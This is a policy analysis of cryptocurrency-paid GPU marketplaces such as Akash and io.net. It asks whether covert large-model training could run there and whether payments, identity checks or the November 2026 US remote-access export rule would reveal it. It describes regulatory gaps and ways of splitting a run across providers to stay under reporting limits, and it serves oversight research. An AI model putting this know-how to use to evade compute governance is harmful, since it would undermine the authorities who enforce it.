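# Decentralized GPU rental marketplaces paid in cryptocurrency: could they host covert AI training, and would the payments show it?

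## How GPU marketplaces paid in cryptocurrency work

A decentralized GPU marketplace is a platform where people rent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in artificial intelligence, from many independent owners and pay in cryptocurrency. These providers include data centres with spare machines, cryptocurrency miners and, lately, people with a gaming computer at home. The platform owns little or no hardware. It runs the software that matches renters with providers and settles the bill. Better-known examples include Akash, io.net and Render. The sector is small. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an overview from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, puts the tokens of AI and decentralized computing projects at roughly 1 to 2% of the value of all cryptocurrency.

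These markets concern policymakers because some laws now attach duties to training very large AI models, and authorities can enforce those duties only if they can detect the training.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies and extend together, one batch of entries (a block) at a time. On a public blockchain, anyone can read the entries, and nobody can change an old one unnoticed. The entries refer to wallets, which are accounts that their holders control with secret keys. The ledger shows only a wallet's address, a string of characters, and not its holder's name. A wallet is self-hosted if its holder keeps the key. When an exchange keeps the key instead, it usually knows who the holder is.

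Most of these marketplaces issue a token, a cryptocurrency of their own. Its price fluctuates, which makes it awkward for paying rent, so some platforms also accept stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that their issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. A common one is USDC, issued by the American company Circle. The rental process depends on programs that run on a blockchain and can hold money and release it according to fixed rules.

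### One rental on Akash

Akash is a good example because its orders, bids and leases are all recorded on a public blockchain. According to Akash Network's guide for renters, *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the renter first writes a short file listing the software to run, the hardware it needs, the highest price the renter will pay and, optionally, a location. The renter then sends a transaction from a wallet, with a deposit of at least about five dollars in Akash's own compute credit. This creates an order on the marketplace, which stays open for about five minutes.

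Providers have already registered on the same blockchain and published their capacity, location and GPU models. Their software checks each new order and bids automatically if the machines fit. Most bids arrive within 30 to 120 seconds, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*, and none may exceed the renter's maximum price. The provider puts down a deposit with each bid and gets it back when the bid closes. Renters can choose to deal only with providers that have passed a security audit, which doesn't cover the renters themselves.

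When the renter accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease that ties the renter's order to one provider at one price. The renter waits until then to send the provider the full instructions for the job, which go over a direct encrypted connection and never reach the blockchain. The provider's machines download the software and normally start it within a minute. The procedure itself doesn't require the renter's name, though the law or the platform's website may.

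The deposit is held in escrow, where neither side can simply take it. Rent falls due with every block, about every six seconds. Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* explains that moving tokens at every block would cause performance and security problems, so the escrow account lets the debt build up without a separate transfer each time. The renters' guide gives an example bid of 0.01 credits per block, with a credit worth about a dollar. At 600 blocks an hour, this comes to 6 credits an hour, 144 a day and about 4,320 in a 30-day month. The minimum deposit would cover that lease for 50 minutes, so anyone renting for weeks has to deposit far more or keep topping up.

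A lease ends when the renter closes it, when the provider closes it (which is rare) or when the escrow runs out, in which case the machines stop immediately. Unspent money returns to the renter. A renter can change the software on a running lease but needs a new lease to add GPUs or other hardware. One request can cover several groups of machines, but each group gets separate bids and a separate lease, and may get a different provider. Somebody who wanted hundreds of GPUs from Akash would therefore probably leave behind several leases.

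### Where the rent goes

Akash has twice changed how renters pay. At first they paid in its token, AKT, and bore the risk of changes in its price. Then the network began accepting stablecoins such as USDC. Revenue grew, but demand for AKT weakened, and Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash* gives that weaker demand as the reason for a third payment system. The new system launched on 23 March 2026, according to *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026).

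Renters on Akash now pay in ACT, a credit pegged to the dollar that they cannot sell or transfer to anyone else. When a renter pays with AKT, Akash's token, the system takes the AKT out of circulation ("burns" it) and issues ACT of the same dollar value. A renter can also pay dollars by credit card on Akash's website, which buys AKT on the open market and converts it to ACT in the same way, so the renter never needs to own any cryptocurrency. The two purchases look much alike on the blockchain, except that with a card payment the AKT can come from the website's wallet instead of the renter's. The card payment also leaves a banking record.

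When the rent is due, the process runs in reverse. If a renter buys $1,000 of credit while AKT is at $1.14, the system burns about 877 AKT and issues 1,000 ACT. The provider later gets $1,000 worth of AKT at the price on the day of payment, which is about 667 AKT if the price has risen to $1.50, or about 1,111 if it has fallen to $0.90. In Akash's design proposal, the system pays this AKT straight to the provider, but in Akash Network's *BME Testnet Overview* and Javed's report, the provider receives ACT and exchanges it for AKT. The provider's income is the same either way, but an investigator would have to look for a different entry.

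In both versions, tracing a payment from one transfer to the next would lead into a common pool, because the tokens the provider receives are not the ones the renter paid. The lease connects the renter to the provider. Under an emergency rule, if the AKT in reserve falls below 90% of the value of the outstanding credits, the system stops issuing ACT and renters can pay in AKT directly. A search for ACT payments alone would miss these AKT payments.

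The arrangement is about to change again. Daodu (2026) reports in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* that, in a vote that closed on 2 November 2026, 97.3% of the AKT used to vote favoured reissuing the token on Solana, a larger blockchain that many projects share. The vote covered only the token. Moving the marketplace requires a second vote, which has no date yet, and a trial of at least six weeks with at least 25 providers. So for some time an investigator may find AKT on two blockchains but the leases on only one of them.

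Akash also plans to sell capacity in advance. *Akash launches forward market for future GPU capacity* (Bacudo, 2026) describes contracts in which a buyer fixes a price now for GPUs in one or more later calendar months, and the provider must deliver actual computing, not cash. A pilot for "certified participants" should start in the first quarter of 2027, and general access in the second. This matters more for training than for most uses, because a large training run needs many machines at once for weeks or months, and today's auction offers only what is free at that moment.

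### The other marketplaces

The other marketplaces work on the same general idea but handle payments differently. On io.net, renters can pay by card, in USDC or in the platform's IO token. io.net pays providers under a separate formula, which DEXTools' *io.net Overhauls Tokenomics With Demand-Linked Incentive Dynamic Engine* dates to 11 June 2026. It sets a target in dollars and releases just enough IO tokens, at the current market price, to meet it. It then burns at least half of the remaining revenue, according to its announcement, *Introducing the Incentive Dynamic Engine*.

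Render, which began by renting out GPUs for 3D graphics, uses a burn-and-mint design related to Akash's. Wu found that Render still issues more tokens than it burns, though the gap narrowed sharply in 2025. Nosana, a smaller marketplace whose token is NOS, was still posting monthly updates as of 30 April 2026. Aethir, whose token is ATH, mainly rents data-centre machines to companies.

Vast.ai only partly fits this category. Its machines come from independent owners who set their own prices, but it has no token and does not record leases on a blockchain. Renters buy credit in advance, by card or in cryptocurrency through the payment firms BitPay and Crypto.com, and Vast.ai deducts the rent second by second, according to its *Billing* page. A blockchain would show only the cryptocurrency purchases of credit. The company's own books record how the credit is spent, including GPU time, storage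 and data traffic for each rented machine. For an investigator with legal powers over the company, those books could be more useful than any public ledger.

In addition to rent, many networks give providers tokens to attract machines, whether or not a customer rents them. The extreme case in Wu's comparison is Chutes, the leading sub-network of a larger network called Bittensor, which paid out 20 to 40 times more in token rewards than it earned from customers. Tokens arriving in a provider's wallet are therefore poor evidence on their own that anyone rented the machine.

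Customers spend modest sums on these platforms. Spending on Akash passed $5 million in early 2026, which Javed gives as the total for its whole history. Past sales reflect demand, so they don't show how many machines the platforms could actually supply.

### Volunteer training networks and ordinary clouds

GPU rental marketplaces are easily confused with projects in which volunteers train a model together, such as Templar, which ran on Bittensor, and Psyche, from the company Nous Research. In these projects, volunteers contribute GPUs, the network checks their work, and those who do useful work can earn tokens. In early 2026, more than 70 independent operators trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in this way. Wu calls this the largest decentralized effort of its kind up to then and reports that the model matched openly available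 commercial models on standard tests.

On a marketplace, the renter decides what the machines do and keeps the result. In a volunteer network, everybody works on the same model, and the organisers advertise the project because they need people to join, so it is poorly suited to covert training. But if volunteers can train a large model over ordinary internet connections, a developer who rents the same kind of machines might use the same methods in private.

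Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say that policy discussions confuse distributed training with decentralised training. They propose using "distributed training" for a run that one organisation coordinates across several distant places, and "decentralised training" for a run on community machines with no central coordinator. By these definitions, a hidden developer who rents from forty providers on a decentralized marketplace is doing distributed training. The machines have many owners, but one party controls the run, pays for it and owns the model, so an investigator has somebody to find.

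Ordinary cloud companies that accept cryptocurrency differ from these marketplaces because the customer has an account with a single company that runs the service and keeps the billing records. An authority therefore knows which company to question, whatever currency the customer used. Vultr takes bitcoin, ether, USDC and several others through BitPay. DigitalOcean takes stablecoins from more than 400 kinds of wallet, but only from some customers.

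### How to measure a training run

A training run is the process of building a model by showing it a great deal of data and adjusting its parameters a little at each step. The usual measure of its size is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP. For language models a common rule of thumb is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text,

where a piece of text is a word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2.4 trillion pieces comes to about 10^24 FLOP. The speed of a chip, by contrast, is a number of operations *per second*, and the two are easy to mix up because people often write both as "FLOPS".

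Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, is the common yardstick for hardware. It can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format usually used for training. An H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same speed. An RTX 4090 gaming card is about a sixth of an H100-equivalent. Akash has begun to accept these cards from people who own them at home, for running models that are already trained. The measure ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot in training, so six RTX 4090s are not as good as one H100 in practice.

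No chip sustains its top speed throughout a training run. At 40% of top speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run data centre, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. The table applies that rate to the three sizes of training run that matter most in law and policy.

| Threshold | Total FLOP | H100 GPU-hours | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit proposed for an international agreement | 10^24 | about 700,000 | about 320 |
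| EU AI Act | 10^25 | about 7 million | about 3,200 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | about 70 million | about 32,000 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define "frontier models", whose developers must make certain disclosures to the public and the state. Neither law forbids the training. A proposed treaty would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, but no government is bound by it today. A company in Europe that secretly trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore break no duty under the EU threshold, though it would violate the proposed treaty if that were in force.

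All three count the total operations used to train a model, so dividing a run among twenty providers does not bring it under the limit, though it makes the total harder to see. Kryś and colleagues call dividing a run this way "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. In 2025 they judged that new training methods had made it much more feasible and that work on identity checks was not keeping up, but they were unsure how likely anyone was to try it.

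### The question

A developer who wants to train a large model in secret normally has to buy or rent chips. Buying several thousand is expensive and produces invoices, bank transfers, shipping papers and sometimes export licences. Renting from a large cloud company produces a contract and a customer account. In both cases a firm knows who paid, and an authority can ask it.

Renting from strangers for cryptocurrency might leave a different trail. On a platform like Akash, part of that trail is public and permanent, unlike bank records. But it identifies people only by wallet address, and nobody necessarily has a duty to read it. Covert training would fail unless a developer could rent enough machines this way to pass 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, get them to work on one model over the internet, and pay for them without any firm along the way having to establish who the customer is or anyone noticing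 the pattern in the ledger.

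## Whether the marketplace must know who is renting

No general US law requires companies that rent out computers to verify their customers' identities. American firms must not serve people under sanctions, and since 19 November 2026 an export rule has placed restrictions on some large rentals to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Beyond these rules, each marketplace decides what to ask of its customers. Some require only a funded wallet, while at least one requires a government identity document and a live face check.

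### What the platforms ask for

There are two ways to rent on Akash. One is for a renter who already holds cryptocurrency to deal directly with the marketplace's program from a self-hosted wallet. Akash Network's *Billing & Credits* lists "transacting without intermediaries" as an advantage of paying this way. Because no company stands between the renter and the program, there is nobody to ask for the renter's name.

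The other way to rent on Akash is through Console, a website that accepts cards, bank transfers, Amazon Pay and Cash App. The company that runs Console can set conditions, and these have become stricter for newcomers. The free trial once gave $10 of credit with no sign-up and no card, and Akash Network's *Console*, a proposal for improving the site, noted that competitors were more restrictive. The trial described in Akash Network's *Getting Started* gives $1 and requires a credit card "for identity verification only", to prevent abuse. This check is light because the company learns little more than that the card works, although the bank that issued the card has normally verified its holder.

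On io.net, independent suppliers in 138 countries own the GPUs, while a company handles the matching, the billing and the software on the machines, according to Own Your Mind, a personal website. As it stood in July 2024, io.net's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to collect names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers and job titles. The policy doesn't show that the company requires these details or checks them against a document. Vast.ai, as described above, sells prepaid credit to account holders and keeps its own records of what they rent.

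RunPod, a GPU rental company that has also listed machines belonging to independent hosts, relies on users' own declarations. According to ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*, a summary of RunPod's terms, users must state that they are not on US sanctions lists, located in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or certain occupied parts of Ukraine, or acting for the Venezuelan government. RunPod can close the account of anyone who breaks this promise. The terms do not name China, so an unsanctioned company in Beijing could truthfully make the declaration. Sanctions and chip export controls cover different countries, so a platform that screens carefully for sanctions may not check for the customers that the export rules concern.

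MicroDC, a small marketplace, has the strictest terms. Before using it, both renters and providers must confirm an email address and phone number, upload a government identity document and pass a "liveness check", which tests that a real person is in front of the camera. So no technical obstacle prevents a GPU marketplace from verifying its customers as a bank does. But written terms are poor evidence of how carefully a company applies them, and MicroDC is too small to show whether a large platform would lose business by requiring the same checks.

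| Entrance | What the renter supplies | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Akash, directly | A funded wallet | A program on a blockchain |
| Akash, through Console | An account and a card or other means of payment | A company |
| io.net | Contact details, which the company "may collect" | A company |
| Vast.ai | An account and prepaid credit | A company |
| RunPod | A declaration about sanctions and embargoes | A company |
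| MicroDC | Email, phone, identity document and live face check | A company |

Apart from MicroDC, the platforms seem to put more weight on a provider's machines than on the provider's identity. Akash's register of providers describes their hardware, and Homenode, its scheme for people with a GPU at home, collects wallet addresses to pay rewards, according to Akash Network. Still, providers are generally easier to find than renters, because their machines stay in one place, draw power and can be reached at a network address for as long as they are on offer.

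Five of the six entrances have a company behind them, which matters more for policy than the differences between their forms. A government can order a company to ask for a passport, but not a program that many computers run jointly. In that case, it could place the duty on the providers, who have names and addresses.

### The Brisbane servers

The best-documented case of anonymous rental comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported in August 2024 that brokers were helping Chinese engineers use Nvidia chips that the United States had barred from China. Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, told the newspaper he had persuaded investors in the United States and Dubai to help buy servers with H100 chips. His company put more than 300 of these servers into a data centre in Brisbane, Australia, where they later ran AI models for a company in Beijing. Each server normally holds eight H100s,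 so the deal involved about 2,400 chips. The newspaper also described contracts that identified the parties only by strings of characters, with payment in cryptocurrency.

The claims about the servers are firmer than the claim about anonymity. Aw spoke under a real name, and somebody could check the number of servers, the city and the customer's location. The anonymity is more of a general description of the trade. Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China*, a summary of the story, says that "some" of the engineers rent anonymously with cryptocurrency, but doesn't tie the practice to the Australian servers. It includes no contract, wallet address or payment record, and doesn't name the Beijing company.

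The case is therefore good evidence that a broker could give a Chinese company access to a few thousand H100s, but much weaker evidence that cryptocurrency hid the customer from the machines' suppliers. The newspaper was able to report that the customer was in Beijing, so somebody involved evidently knew.

One company, rather than many unrelated providers, placed all the servers in a single building, where fast local links could connect them, and brokers found the customers. A lease on Akash is paid for in a similar way but otherwise has very little in common with this arrangement.

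The lawyers the newspaper consulted said the buyers, sellers and brokers were breaking no law. They had good grounds for this view at the time, as the history of the rules below explains.

### Larger rentals under ordinary contracts

Chinese companies rented more computing than this in 2025 without using any tokens. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use 32 racks of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Jakarta through the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. The racks hold about 2,300 chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100, so together they are equivalent to more than 5,000 H100s. In December the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent, which owns WeChat, had secured much of the capacity of about 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese data-centre company.

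Both deals left the usual commercial trail of suppliers, equipment purchases and signed contracts, which reporters followed. Megaspeed left a similar trail, and investigators had a company to question at each step. The Singapore company supplies computing to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American agents inspected its sites with Singapore's police.

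As long as a Chinese firm could lawfully sign a contract for thousands of chips in one building, it had little reason to put up with the volatile tokens and scattered machines of a decentralized marketplace. The November 2026 rule has made such contracts harder to get for the companies it covers, so the absence of large anonymous rentals before then is weak evidence about what will happen next.

### How the US rules developed

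American export controls developed around shipments. They required a licence when a chip crossed a border or changed hands abroad, but not when someone used it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Australia could therefore rent chips to a customer in Beijing who was not allowed to buy them.

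A control that took effect in November 2023 partly closed the gap. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* explains that exporters needed a licence if they knew that advanced chips were going to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This applied wherever the company itself was located, so it covered a Chinese-owned cloud provider operating in Malaysia, for example. BIS repeated the point in guidance of 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) interprets that guidance as settling a doubt about whether the control was still in force. But the control concerned the company that received the chips. In the Brisbane case, Aw's company received them, and the Beijing firm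 only used them remotely.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help in cyberattacks. The proposed definition of a cloud service was broad and even included free trials, so it might well have covered American companies that run GPU marketplaces. The duty to report training came from an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the proposal appears never to have become a final rule. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from VOVE ID, which sells identity checks and would gain from such a rule, still says the proposal "could" apply to GPU platforms.

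In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, and published guidance in its place that again addressed cloud access. Compute Law Blog, an anonymous site on chip regulation, summarises the guidance as warning that remote access for restricted users can trigger a licence requirement. The requirement applied only where a supplier knew that the model being trained would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so it did not cover a Chinese company training a commercial chatbot in Jakarta.

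In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. One condition of sale, published in the Federal Register (2026), is that the buyer must use "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. At the time, no American rule required a marketplace renting out H100s to check its customers' identities.

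The same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would extend export controls to remote access, so a licence could depend on who uses a chip as well as where it goes. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that the existing controls let China "access our tech through the cloud". The bill is not law. In mid-November 2026, ABC News reported the House vote and several related bills in the Senate, but mentioned no Senate vote on this one.

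### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted under its existing powers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect, on 19 November 2026, before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still change the wording. BIS's stated aim, in the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to treat remote access more like physical shipments.

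The rule still applies to anyone who exports an advanced chip, ships it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chip will be used in a data centre that will give a "significant" amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company from an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. It applies to data centres "wherever located", although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on data centres *in* embargoed countries. There are more than 20 embargoed countries, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese, but a Singapore company with Singaporean owners doesn't, unless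 it is renting on behalf of somebody who does.

A data centre can also come under the rule after it has bought its chips. If it starts supplying large amounts of computing to a covered customer, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that this holds even if the present owner had no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply. Coverage after purchase is the most important provision for marketplaces, since most of their providers already own their machines and rent them to one customer after another.

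Data centres that were serving covered customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat would worry Datasection, which needs a steady supply of new chips, more than a former cryptocurrency miner who does not plan to buy any. BIS will decide applications case by case. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and the 2009 opinion is an obvious basis for a challenge.

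The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or posts to show people. Tencent runs a social network and might claim the exemption for part of its computing. So whether a rental needs a licence can depend on what the customer runs, and the owner of the machines may be unable to verify that.

The rule also now requires a licence for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, with an exception for American companies. Both parts of the rule would apply to a new deal like INF Tech's, but only the part on remote access would apply to a new deal in Brisbane or Osaka, because Australia and Japan are not among the five countries.

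### The threshold in numbers of chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. This is BIS's measure of a chip's speed. It multiplies the trillions of operations that the chip can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

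and the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or 95 servers of eight. Blackwell chips have a TPP of about 36,000 each, so roughly 330 of them are enough. By this measure the Brisbane servers were about three times over the threshold, INF Tech's racks about seven times, and the 15,000 chips at Datasection about 45 times.

TPP measures computing speed, while the thresholds in the EU AI Act and SB 53 measure total computation. The rule's figure therefore does not depend on how long a rental lasts. At the rate assumed in the table above, 760 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the proposed treaty, in about 38 days. A smaller group would take longer to do the same amount of computation and would stay outside the rule.

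The rule is also unclear about whose computing to add together. Parts of it, and Wiley Rein's summary, apply the threshold to computing for "an entity" from an embargoed country. Other parts, and Morrison Foerster's analysis, refer to "companies". Suppose a data centre rents 80 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms. If the operator must add up the ten rentals, the total is about 12.6 million and it needs a licence. If each firm counts separately, each total is below 1.3 million. Morrison Foerster says companies should comment to BIS on this point, and suggests that operators consider keeping machines for covered customers separate.

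### Do separate providers count as "linked"?

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several buildings, because the rule also adds up computing across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster paraphrases these as sites whose connections let them pool their machines, share work and keep copies of the same data "as a unified whole". A purely digital connection is enough. The term plainly covers a cloud company with four buildings on one private network, but it is harder to apply to forty strangers renting out machines through a marketplace.

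Akash's providers share a list of orders and a payment system, but each runs its own machines. A job that one provider accepts does not move to another when the first is busy, and no provider keeps copies of another's data. It's hard to believe BIS meant that being on the same marketplace is enough to make data centres linked, because using the same booking website would then link them too. The case is closer on io.net, where one company runs the software on everybody's machines and directs the work. That would give an official some basis for treating those machines as one facility.

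But if a renter joins the leases together to train one model, then on a literal reading the renter has linked the data centres, and their computing counts together. Each site typically holds a copy of the model or part of it, and the sites divide the data among themselves and regularly exchange updates. That is very close to sharing resources and replicating data as a unified whole.

But the owners did not do the linking, and they may know nothing about it. The rule places its duties on whoever exports or transfers the chips, here the owners or operators. If the definition depended on the renter's software, forty unconnected businesses could become a single "linked" data centre without changing anything. BIS could defend that result, since the aim is to limit what the customer can do. A court might prefer the narrower reading, in which the operators themselves must have connected their sites.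 That reading seems more likely for a marketplace like Akash, but the question is open, and BIS could settle it in one sentence when it revises the rule.

There is an even more basic doubt about home machines, because a GPU under somebody's desk is not a data centre in the ordinary sense, whatever it connects to.

### What does a provider "know" about an anonymous renter?

Ignorance is not always a defence, because the US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. BIS has long told exporters that they may normally rely on what a customer tells them unless there are warning signs, but that they must not "self-blind" by discouraging customers from giving information.

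An anonymous renter fits badly into this scheme because they give the provider no statement to rely on. The provider sees a wallet address, some software and a stream of payments, none of which shows where the renter is headquartered. People all over the world use self-hosted wallets, so using one is not in itself a sign of a Chinese company.

Another sentence in the rule may require data centres to identify their customers. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that data centres and chip exporters "are required to perform robust due diligence on their customers", including on who owns or controls them, "as part of complying with this new control". ABC News understood this as a duty on overseas data centres serving Chinese and other covered companies to identify their end users. If it is an independent duty, a foreign data centre that rents 800 H100s to an anonymous wallet holder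 has already broken it, whoever the renter is. If the sentence only describes how to avoid acquiring "knowledge", the data centre has broken the rule only if the renter is from a covered country and there were facts pointing that way. The words "as part of complying" favour this weaker reading. A cautious operator would still ask for a name, because the stronger reading is possible and the maximum civil penalty is large, at $374,474 per violation according to Compute Law Blog.

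For a single large provider, the two readings may lead to similar results. A provider that rents out nearly a hundred servers for months, and takes care never to learn who is using them, would look much like someone avoiding the facts. Aw's position would be simpler still, because a broker who sets up servers for a company in Beijing knows where the company is, whether the contract uses names or strings of characters.

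The standard has much less force when many small providers are involved. A server of eight H100s has a TPP of about 126,000, roughly 1% of the threshold. A provider with one such server would have "knowledge" of a forbidden use only if it were aware that the renter belongs to a company from a covered country, that the renter is also using hundreds of chips elsewhere, and that those sites are linked. Even a provider who asked for a passport would learn only the first of these. On Akash, the provider could look up the wallet's other leases on the public ledger, but the rule does not clearly require this, and one company may have several wallets.

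The marketplace is best placed to see the total, but it is doubtful that the rule applies to marketplaces. The duties fall on the "owner, operator" of the data centre "or other party making the transfer". A website that matches renters with providers does not own or operate the machines, and its operator would argue that it transfers nothing. That argument would be harder for io.net to make than for Akash's Console, because io.net controls the software on its suppliers' machines. When a renter uses Akash's program directly, there is no intermediary company to which the rule could apply.

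BIS can also put pressure on governments. It warns in the rule that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export-control system. This could persuade Malaysia to inspect its large data centres. It is less likely to work against a platform with suppliers in 138 countries, because each government would be responsible for only a small part of any one rental.

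### Renters and machines outside the rule

The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and under the export regulations an "in-country" transfer is one within a foreign country. A chip that has stayed in the United States since its purchase has not been exported or transferred in this sense. The rule's licence requirement applies only to exports and transfers, although the words "wherever located" might suggest a wider reach. A provider in Texas who rents H100s to a company in Shanghai therefore seems to be outside the rule, whatever the size of the rental. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to cover remote use itself, which is one reason its supporters still want it.

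The larger limit is that the rule is meant to keep computing power from companies in particular countries, regardless of whether anyone is hiding a training run. A developer from Britain, India or the United States is not a covered customer, so it could rent several thousand H100s abroad without the provider needing a licence under the remote-access control, even if it were concealing the whole project from its own government. If anyone in that transaction has a legal duty to establish the developer's identity, it is more likely to be a firm that handles the payment.

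## Whether the payment passes a firm that must check identity

A renter who starts with money in a bank normally has to buy cryptocurrency from an exchange, and both the bank and the exchange must verify the renter's identity. But nobody has to identify the holder of a self-hosted wallet. Whether a marketplace must identify the people who pay into its escrow depends on whether the law treats it as selling computing or as moving other people's money.

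In the United States, these duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers. The Act covers banks automatically, but it covers cryptocurrency businesses mainly if they are "money transmitters". Money transmitters must register with FinCEN, verify their customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

### From the bank to the renter's wallet

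Suppose an American company moves $100,000 from its bank to an exchange, buys USDC and withdraws it to a self-hosted wallet to pay for GPUs. The bank has identified the company and, under the current rules, anyone who owns at least a quarter of it. FinCEN proposed new rules on these checks in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Bessent Says Proposed FinCEN Rule Cuts Bank Red Tape to Fight Crime* (2026) describes the proposal as both strengthening the checks and reducing paperwork, so it is too early to say whether banks will know more about their customers or less.

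Congress created a register of company owners, but since March 2025 only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States have had to report their owners to it, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). If the renter is an American shell company, an investigator will therefore probably have to get the owner's name from the bank's file.

Even if the exchange is based abroad, it is a money transmitter if it does a substantial part of its business in the United States. In 2023 FinCEN enforced this against Binance, the world's largest exchange, which agreed to a $3.4 billion penalty for violations that included failing to register and failing to report suspicious transactions.

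Both firms look much more closely at where the money comes from than at what it buys. An exchange must report a transaction of $2,000 or more if it suspects a crime or can see no lawful purpose. But buying USDC and withdrawing it is routine, renting GPUs is legal, and training a model above a regulatory threshold is not a financial crime. An exchange could therefore comply fully with the law and serve a covert developer for months with nothing to report. Its records become useful once an investigator has some other reason to request them.

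After the customer withdraws the USDC, no firm holds it. The exchange normally has the customer's name and the address that received the USDC, and it may be the last regulated firm to have both. Some renters have no recent exchange record because they get cryptocurrency another way, such as a mining company that earns bitcoin directly or a business that takes payment in stablecoins.

Vast.ai takes cryptocurrency payments through BitPay and Crypto.com. FinCEN treats companies that process cryptocurrency payments for merchants as money transmitters. However, their contract is with Vast.ai, so they may know much less about the renter than about Vast.ai.

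### The US test for a money transmitter

Under FinCEN's May 2019 guidance, which brought together its earlier rulings on cryptocurrency, a money transmitter is a business that accepts money, or something that substitutes for money, from one person and sends it to another person or place "by any means". A business that moves bitcoin or USDC can therefore be a money transmitter, whatever technology it uses.

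FinCEN sorts people who deal in virtual currency into users, exchangers and administrators. Users, who include renters, obtain it to buy goods or services for themselves and have no duties. An exchanger is in the business of swapping virtual currency for ordinary money or other virtual currency. An administrator issues a virtual currency and has the authority to redeem it (take units out of circulation). Exchangers and administrators are money transmitters unless an exemption applies.

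For businesses that deal with wallets, the guidance turns on four facts:

- who owns the value
- where it is stored
- whether the owner deals directly with the payment system
- whether the business has total independent control over the value.

An exchange that holds its customers' keys is therefore a transmitter, while a company that only supplies wallet software is not.

The exemption that matters most to GPU marketplaces covers businesses that move money only as an "integral" part of selling something else. FinCEN (2014) set out three conditions. The business must provide a good or service besides moving money, the exemption applies only to the provider of that good or service, and moving the money must be necessary to provide it.

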